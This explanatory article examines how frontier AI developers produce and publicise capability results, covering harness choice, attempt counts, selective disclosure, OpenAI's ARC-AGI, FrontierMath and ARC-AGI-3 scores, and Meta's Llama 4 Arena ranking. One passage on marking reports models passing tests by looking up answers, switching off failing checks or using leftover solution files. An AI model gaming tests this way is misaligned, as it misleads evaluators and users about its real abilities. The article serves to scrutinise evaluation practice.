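# Capability demonstrations by frontier AI developers and their part in the race for more powerful models

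## What a capability demonstration is

A capability demonstration is a result that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer publishes to show what its system can do. The most familiar form is a test score. Developers have also shown software that their systems wrote, medal-level results from student mathematics competitions, and proofs that solved mathematical problems open for decades. Most demonstrations that reach the news come from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. These companies include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

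A model is a large program that gains its abilities by training on text, code and other data. Those abilities aren't written out as rules, so nobody can identify them just by reading the program. Someone has to give the model tasks and see how it does, and the company that built it is nearly always the first to do so. Most demonstrations are therefore self-reported results, meaning that the developer produced, scored and published them. In a third-party evaluation, a body that did not build the model runs the test or scores it. Many results fall between the two, such as when a company runs its own model on questions that an outside group wrote.

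A demonstration differs from a product launch, which gives customers something to try, and from a research paper, whose readers expect enough detail to repeat the work. It also differs from a safety test, which testers run to look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and where a high score may be a reason to withhold a model.

The same publication can serve as both a warning and an advertisement. When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests, alongside the announcement and prices. Suppose the developer reports in the card that the model found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to those responsible for fixing them. An official in charge of network security will read this as a warning, while a company looking for a tool to find flaws in its own code will read it as a recommendation.

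### The main kinds

The most common demonstration is a score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare models. One example is OpenAI's December 2024 scores on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles. Some rankings serve the same purpose without a fixed set of tasks. Meta cited one for its Llama 4 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

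Benchmarks are easy to run and compare, but test problems or their answers can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A contaminated model may score higher than it would on problems it had not been trained on. The usual defence is a held-out set of test problems that the developer never receives, so no model can have trained on them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, keeps part of its test material private for this reason and plans to raise the share. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a testing programme on the same principle in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

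A contest guards against contamination because its organisers write new problems each year. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* lists several results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual competition for school students, including a silver medal for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof in 2024. But an Olympiad has only six problems, so solving one more or one fewer can change the colour of the medal.

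Some developers show something their system built. For example, Anthropic published a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, written by sixteen AI agents. (An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor, choosing its own next step.) Anyone who has such an artefact can test it, but it doesn't show the failed attempts or the help that people gave.

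Outsiders have less evidence for judging a demonstration when it involves an internal model, one that the developer uses or tests but has not released. The best-known case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced but withheld from the public. In such cases, outsiders depend on the company's account and on the partners it chooses to give access.

Solutions to open problems have become the most prized demonstrations. Examples include OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that came out of work with Anthropic's Claude. An open problem has no answer key that could have leaked into the training data, which rules out the most obvious form of contamination, although the literature may still contain a forgotten solution.

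Finally, companies publish measurements of their own work, such as the share of their code that AI now writes. These results are the hardest kind for an outsider to repeat, because the company supplies the work, chooses the measure and keeps the records.

### From model to headline

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and wants to show that it can repair faulty software. A few weeks later, a headline says that the model "solves 80% of real programming tasks". Getting from that aim to the headline takes a series of decisions, most of them reasonable on their own. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a useful guide to these decisions. Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union wrote it for independent testers. It was written with simpler question-and-answer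 tests in mind, but it notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

The developer first chooses a task. Its staff may have run the model on a dozen benchmarks and found that it did unusually well on one. They can have good reasons to drop some of the others. For example, a benchmark is "saturated" when the top models all score so high that the result no longer separates them. But the model may simply have done badly on some of the dropped tests, and a reader who sees one score can't tell how many others there were. The reader also can't search the training data for the test problems.

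The developer then needs a harness, the software that provides the model's prompts, tools and memory during a task and sets its retry rules. The harness determines, for example, whether the model can run its repaired program and read the error messages before submitting it. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), the average solve rate of the same six model variants ranged from 2.14% to 9.27% depending on the harness. The tasks were hard for those models, and the spread may well be narrower for stronger ones, but a fourfold difference from the harness alone is enough to reverse a ranking.

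The team will also adjust the harness until the model does well. Testers call this capability elicitation, and it is legitimate because a clumsy set-up can hide the model's abilities. It becomes a problem when the team tunes the harness on the same tasks that supply the final score. The network's guide suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the remaining 20–30%. It lists failing to separate the two sets among the most common and consequential mistakes.

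Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% and the benchmark has 100 tasks. Chance alone moves the score by about 5 points either way (the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points). If a team tries five equally good harnesses and keeps the best score, it can expect to report about 66% if the scores vary independently. Scores on the same tasks would be somewhat correlated, so the gain would be smaller. The reported score still rises without anyone cheating, and readers can't tell from the published figure that four other runs were discarded.

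A score also depends on the computing budget. Developers can let a model reason for longer before it answers, which generally raises its score and always raises the cost. A headline score of 80% doesn't show whether each repair cost a few cents or a few thousand dollars. Even specialists often leave this out. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit of papers that introduced well-known tests, found that none of the eight papers on agent benchmarks gave the cost of running the models or completely described its harness. These papers were introducing tests, which suggests that the omission is more a habit of the field than a sales tactic.

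The number of attempts can change a score more than anything else on the list. If a developer counts a task as solved when any one of *k* independent tries succeeds, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance on a single try. A model that gets a task right on half its tries therefore has a 94% chance of solving it in four. Researchers write the single-try and four-try measures as pass@1 and pass@4, but headlines tend to omit the suffix. Scores also vary between runs with identical settings, and headlines rarely have room to report this variation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, gives an example of how to report it, with a mean of 47.3% over ten full runs and a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%.

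A person or a program must then mark the answers. Automatic checks usually mark software repairs, and a second language model often marks essays. Testers ought to compare that model's marks with human marks on a sample. Models sometimes find ways to pass without doing the work. The network's guide mentions models that looked up the answers online, switched off the checks that were failing, or came across solution files left in the test environment. To catch this, a person or a scanning program has to go through the transcripts of the model's work, so an outsider who has only the score cannot detect it.

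Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and omitting the rest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state whether they tested under other conditions and to report those results, partly to guard against cherry-picking. But there are good reasons for some omissions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) raises the possibility that developers withhold details because they could help attackers or are commercially valuable, and suggests giving the full details to an independent third party instead.

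So the imaginary 80% might be the model's score with the best of five harnesses, four attempts per task and the largest available budget. A customer who runs the same model once with ordinary settings might see 50%, and both figures would be true.

Very little of this chain is made public. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and checked them for the basic settings another tester would need to rerun them. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. For 180 pairs, both the developer and an outsider had reported scores. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

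A score can be accurate even when its settings are not reported. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) used a single outside harness and recovered the published figure, within its confidence interval, for 61 of 66 pairs of model and benchmark. This is reassuring about released models on well-known coding tests, but outsiders cannot check an internal model's scores this way because they cannot run the model.

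### Proofs and Lean

A mathematical proof avoids much of the difficulty, because a reader can check the finished argument without knowing how many attempts failed. The budget and the amount of human help are still hard to see. But checking a long proof can take specialists months, and AI models are good at writing arguments that look right but contain a gap, so some developers publish proofs that a computer can check.

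Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The user writes the theorem as a formal statement, followed by the proof. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (the starting assumptions), whether a person or a model wrote it. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one that people care about. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a proof of hundreds of pages but a short statement, so a person need only confirm that the Lean version of the statement is faithful. Even this takes care, since the statement relies on definitions that may be unexpected. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* places unreviewed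 AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For the riskiest cases, it recommends a tool called the comparator, which rechecks the proof in isolation and confirms that the theorem it proves matches a statement written separately by someone the reader trusts. The reader still relies on that person to get the statement right, because software cannot check this.

### The audiences and the pace of the contest

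Different audiences use these results for different purposes. Customers use them to decide what to buy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Investors look for evidence that very large spending is producing something. Researchers with a choice of employers want to know which developer is ahead, and governments want to know how the systems could affect security and jobs. Rivals learn what is possible and what score they now have to beat. All of these groups rely on a form of evidence for which consistent practices, in NIST's words, "are only beginning to emerge".

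The contest between rival developers is close. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in 2026 it counted how long each leading model had held the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then through June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these later leads, at 98 days.

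The count is of models, so a company can overtake itself, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, however small. It estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks, while its uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader when the count ended, runs from 158 to 170. Some of the 17 changes may therefore be noise. Epoch judges that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several models' stays at the top, which would still leave them far shorter than GPT-4's year. The index also includes scores that developers reported themselves, so the choices behind a single headline figure can affect who appears to lead.

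## OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model with record scores on two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. By September 2026 its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had come close to a perfect score on later versions of both. Outside organisations wrote these benchmarks and ran many of the tests, so the public record is unusually clear about how a headline score changes with the model, budget or harness.

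### What the two tests ask

ARC-AGI began in 2019 as a set of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. It is run by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a simple task, the rule might be to colour the inside of a blue outline yellow. The rule changes from task to task, so memorised answers should be of little use. People find most of these puzzles easy, but according to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

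FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate mathematics to problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level. A model submits a short program rather than a proof. The program returns the answer, often a whole number, and a computer marks it. This makes marking easy, but a model can score by a route that the problem's author never intended. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that the model apparently solved by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

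### The o3 announcement

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, in the last of a series of daily livestreams. ARC Prize had itself tested the model, and presented the results alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The test used 100 tasks that ARC Prize does not publish, at two computing budgets that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing.

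ARC Prize now estimates that o3 cost $26 a task on the smaller budget and $4,560 a task on the larger one, while paying a person costs about $5 a task. o3 had no price in December 2024, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers charge for) by another model's price, and it has changed that price twice. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded an original estimate of $6,677 for the smaller-budget run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772 for the same run, apparently because that row missed the latest repricing. At that row's rate, the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for the leaderboard it topped.

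OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set. The rules allowed this, since the set is meant for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and didn't know how much it had helped. ARC Prize nevertheless called the result a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks. It also said that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The model still failed some very easy puzzles. A large ensemble of low-cost entries to ARC Prize's own competition could already reach 81% on another private set, so the benchmark had limited room left to measure progress even before o3.

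OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, and its scores were much lower than in December. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that figure off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, which suggests that the unfinished tasks were harder. Reported alone, the 82% could have given the impression that little had changed since December.

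OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had tuned the released model for chat and products, had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, and did not offer customers the level of computing that the preview had used. The December scores were genuine, but OpenAI never released the system that achieved them to the public. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, the released model scored below 3%. Progress on this set was slower for a while. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team in that year's open-source competition reached 24.03%.

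### Two FrontierMath scores for o3

OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself. On the December livestream Mark Chen, then its senior vice president of research, said that o3 had scored over 25% with a large computing budget, when every model on the market was below 2%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released o3 and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the gap as a reason to examine benchmark claims more closely. Most people remembered only the 25%, but that was the top of a published range. A report carried by BusinessGhana pointed out that OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

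Several differences could explain the gap. OpenAI confirmed that the model had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, and that the two tests covered different problems. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290.

The choice of problems probably can't account for the whole difference. A score of 10% on the 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the 290 include the earlier 180, and all 29 correct answers were among those, the score on the 180 would still be only 16%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, the harness, the computing budget or chance. Nobody has published the runs that would separate these causes, such as a run of the preview model in Epoch's harness. On ARC-AGI, the same preview model gained 12 points from more computing alone, which shows how much the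 budget could matter.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

The 25% score also drew criticism because Epoch had announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The Decoder, a technology news site, dates the disclosure to 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3. The terms of the funding stayed unclear until one of Epoch's contractors complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

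Epoch AI conceded most of the facts in its reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would receive the questions in that set but not the answers. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It had asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had not prevented Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch admitted that many of them had not known.

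When OpenAI announced its 25% score, it had run the test itself on problems whose answers it could read, and the held-out set meant to guard against this was unfinished. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. In a comment under the forum post, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and one reader replied that Epoch should get the agreement in writing. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

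Later models offer some indirect evidence on whether access to solutions raised OpenAI's scores. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of these problems and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. In an earlier Tier 4 run reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro also did better on held-out problems, which made up five of the eight it solved but only 20 of the 48 in the tier.

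This makes it unlikely that these models had simply memorised the answers, but they could still have had a smaller advantage. With 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, chance alone moves the difference between the groups by about 7 or 8 points either way, so a real benefit of several points could go undetected. OpenAI also had access to the held-out questions in those tiers. The comparison concerns later models than o3, so it doesn't change Glazer's assessment of the December figure.

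### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with a baseline from tests on about 500 members of the public. People can solve every game, but not everyone does so efficiently. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

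OpenAI's models did badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and in July 2026 the company published its explanation, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

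OpenAI had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and The Decoder reported the post as a claim to have beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the mechanism is plausible, and Chollet largely accepted the point. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

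ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results together on 3 September 2026. Its Standard harness is the same for every company. The model can carry forward the notes it chooses to write, and nothing else of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness adds the features that the developer built for its own model, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the unpublished games, with the total cost of each run (rounded here to the nearest $100):

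| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter also cost less in every row. Memory between turns evidently matters a great deal in a game that players must learn by playing.

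OpenAI said at the launch that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize agreed that this was a major advance but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not do.

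The adapter score is more informative for a customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's own software, but the Standard score is safer for comparing companies until rivals also have adapter scores. Comparing an adapter score with a Standard score is a mistake. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had done this by putting Astra's adapter score of 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still an eightfold gain in one generation of models.

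A harness built for the games can score even higher. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one, Tycho, that reached 100% on the public games in July 2026 at a cost of $2,986. Its developers could study those games beforehand, and Chollet's rule would exclude a purpose-built system, so this result is weaker evidence than Astra's score on unpublished games.

### Errors in FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its FrontierMath runs and found that 57% of the Tier 1–3 problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that the models of the day would solve fewer than 70% however many times they tried. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After human checks, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch corrected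 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Faults in the test therefore accounted for part of the models' apparent limits. o3's scores of 25% and 10% both came from the faulty version, so neither reliably measures how much of this mathematics it could do. The errors don't obviously explain the gap between the two scores, because they would have lowered both. Coding benchmarks have had similar faults.

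The Decoder reported that Epoch's first scores on the corrected Tier 4 were 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra. Epoch scores models on the 41 Tier 4 problems it keeps private, so 98% corresponds to missing one problem, and the tier is now saturated.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes Epoch AI's next benchmark, a set of 68 questions posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with one attempt per problem and at most $300 of computing and 72 hours.

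The design addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about AI's successes in mathematics, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote in *FrontierMath Erdős*: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They argue that without the failures, readers have "a numerator without a denominator". Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models Epoch tested, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

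Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across everything it tried, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Outcome | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
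| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

A press release could truthfully say that the model had solved five important open problems, one of them for $47, without mentioning that all 172 of Epoch's completed attempts on 56 of the other problems failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The fixed-budget run found fewer solutions but cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved.

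The count of two leaves out a third problem that Astra solved. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the run at an older model's prices and mistakenly gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget. In that run Astra also settled problem 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, and Astra disproved this by finding sets whose largest number falls below any such fraction. The solution cost $405 at Astra's actual prices, which was over the budget, so Epoch removed it from the score.

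The 3% may understate what Astra can do in mathematics, because the model has to both find a proof and write it in Lean. For an earlier OpenAI result on another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof needed. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions weren't held to a common budget or number of attempts, so the total isn't comparable with Astra's 3%.

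## Meta's Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, unlike ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, whose problems have right answers. In April 2025 Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena rating that put its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, in second place. A special version of Maverick had earned that rating, but the version Meta released came 32nd. Later that month, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the site before the launch. This raised the question of how much a developer gains by testing many versions and publishing only the best score.

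### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the voting works. A visitor types a prompt, and the site chooses two models to answer it, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards.

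A plain win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two ratings. If the models have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, then on Arena's scale

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the votes that pick a winner, and one rated 200 points above should win 76%. The method can compare two models that were never paired, as long as they share opponents. Many people call the ratings "Elo scores", after the chess rating system that the site used at first.

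Blind voting stops a famous name from swaying the result, and visitors bring new prompts every day, so there is no fixed test to leak. But a vote records only a preference, and voters who don't know the right answer may choose the one that sounds more confident or friendly.

### The version that scored 1417

In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, Meta said Maverick had a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this score placed the experimental version above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta disclosed that this was a special model by calling it an "experimental chat version", but the sentence was about Maverick, so a reader could easily take 1417 as the released model's rating. Outsiders who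 read Meta's documentation more closely found that the company had optimised the tested version for "conversationality".

Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results to show what voters had preferred. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and that Meta had not read the rules as Arena expected developers to. Arena also promised to change its policies and to test the version that Meta had released on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That version was on the leaderboard by 11 April, and a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* listed it in 32nd place. Arena could test it within days because anyone could download Maverick, whereas outsiders had waited four months to test a released o3.

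Meta did not deny the difference. All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance* reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that the one on Arena was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well" there. The problem was that Meta advertised this version's rating alongside a different model. Customising a model for chat is ordinary, and Meta could have released the chat version as a product.

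In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the Financial Times a harsher account. The Decoder quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds that, by his account, the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving to start his own company. His remark suggests that the practice went beyond Arena, though the published quotations don't name the other benchmarks.

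### The 27 private models

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Arena's records from January 2024 to April 2025. They combined data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the others came from universities and a nonprofit institute. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer match-ups than its rivals.

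Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. To identify the developers, the researchers collected about 5,800 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a Meta total of 43.

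This method can misattribute a model, as the paper acknowledges, because models don't always identify themselves correctly. The period was also the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta had the most reason to test. But Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published point-by-point reply to the paper, though it disputed several others.

The researchers did not have the private models' scores, so it is unknown whether the version that scored 1417 was the best of the 27, or how many of the 27 were versions of Maverick.

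### Publishing the best of many attempts

Picking the best of several ratings inflates the result in the same way as picking the best of five harnesses. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each receives about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each rating then has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will on average be 2.0 standard errors, or about 20 points, above the true value, and the published score will be inflated by that amount if the company publishes only that rating. The table gives the expected excess for other numbers of versions.

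| Versions tested | Excess with 1,200 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

A rating 20 points too high would make a model appear to win 53% of its votes against an equally good rival. Few users would notice such a difference, but it can move the model up several places on a leaderboard where many models have similar ratings.

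The calculation assumes that the versions are equally good, that their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the company chooses by Arena rating alone. It also assumes that the published rating uses the same votes the company used to choose. Votes cast after the choice don't have this bias, so if Arena added 2,000 of them to the winner's original 1,200, the expected excess would fall from 20 points to about 7 or 8.

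In practice, versions differ in quality. If their true ratings also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best measured rating would be about 28 points above the average version's. Roughly half of that gap would come from luck and half from a real advantage with Arena's voters.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

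Arena objected that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the paper's argument that a developer can choose the higher of two scores that differ only by luck. Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. One of the paper's summaries claims a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while a simulation in its main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread behind the 100-point figure arbitrarily, and put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 for that many versions and votes, and would give slightly less if it allowed for ties.

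A gain of 100 points from testing ten versions would require their measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from twenty versions would require about 27. Errors from a few thousand votes are much smaller than these spreads, so most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between versions. Arena argued that this is good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the model that wins the most votes on Arena may not be the best at other things.

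Luck probably explains little of Maverick's fall. In Cohere's tests, models were about four rating points apart, and at that spacing, 30 places would be a gap of roughly 120 points. This estimate is rough because the spacing varies along the leaderboard, but it is far more than the 20 points that luck could add to the best of 27. Most of the difference must have come from Meta's tuning.

In an earlier response, Arena said that developers cannot simply report their highest test score, since it publishes a score only for the model they release. Willison thought this missed the point, because a company could still test dozens of models, release the one that scored highest and leave the other results unpublished. Maverick's second place was also an exception to Arena's rule, since Meta had not released the version that earned it.

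### Access to prompts and votes

A developer that runs its own model for Arena also learns what visitors ask, because it receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of match-ups, compared with a daily maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

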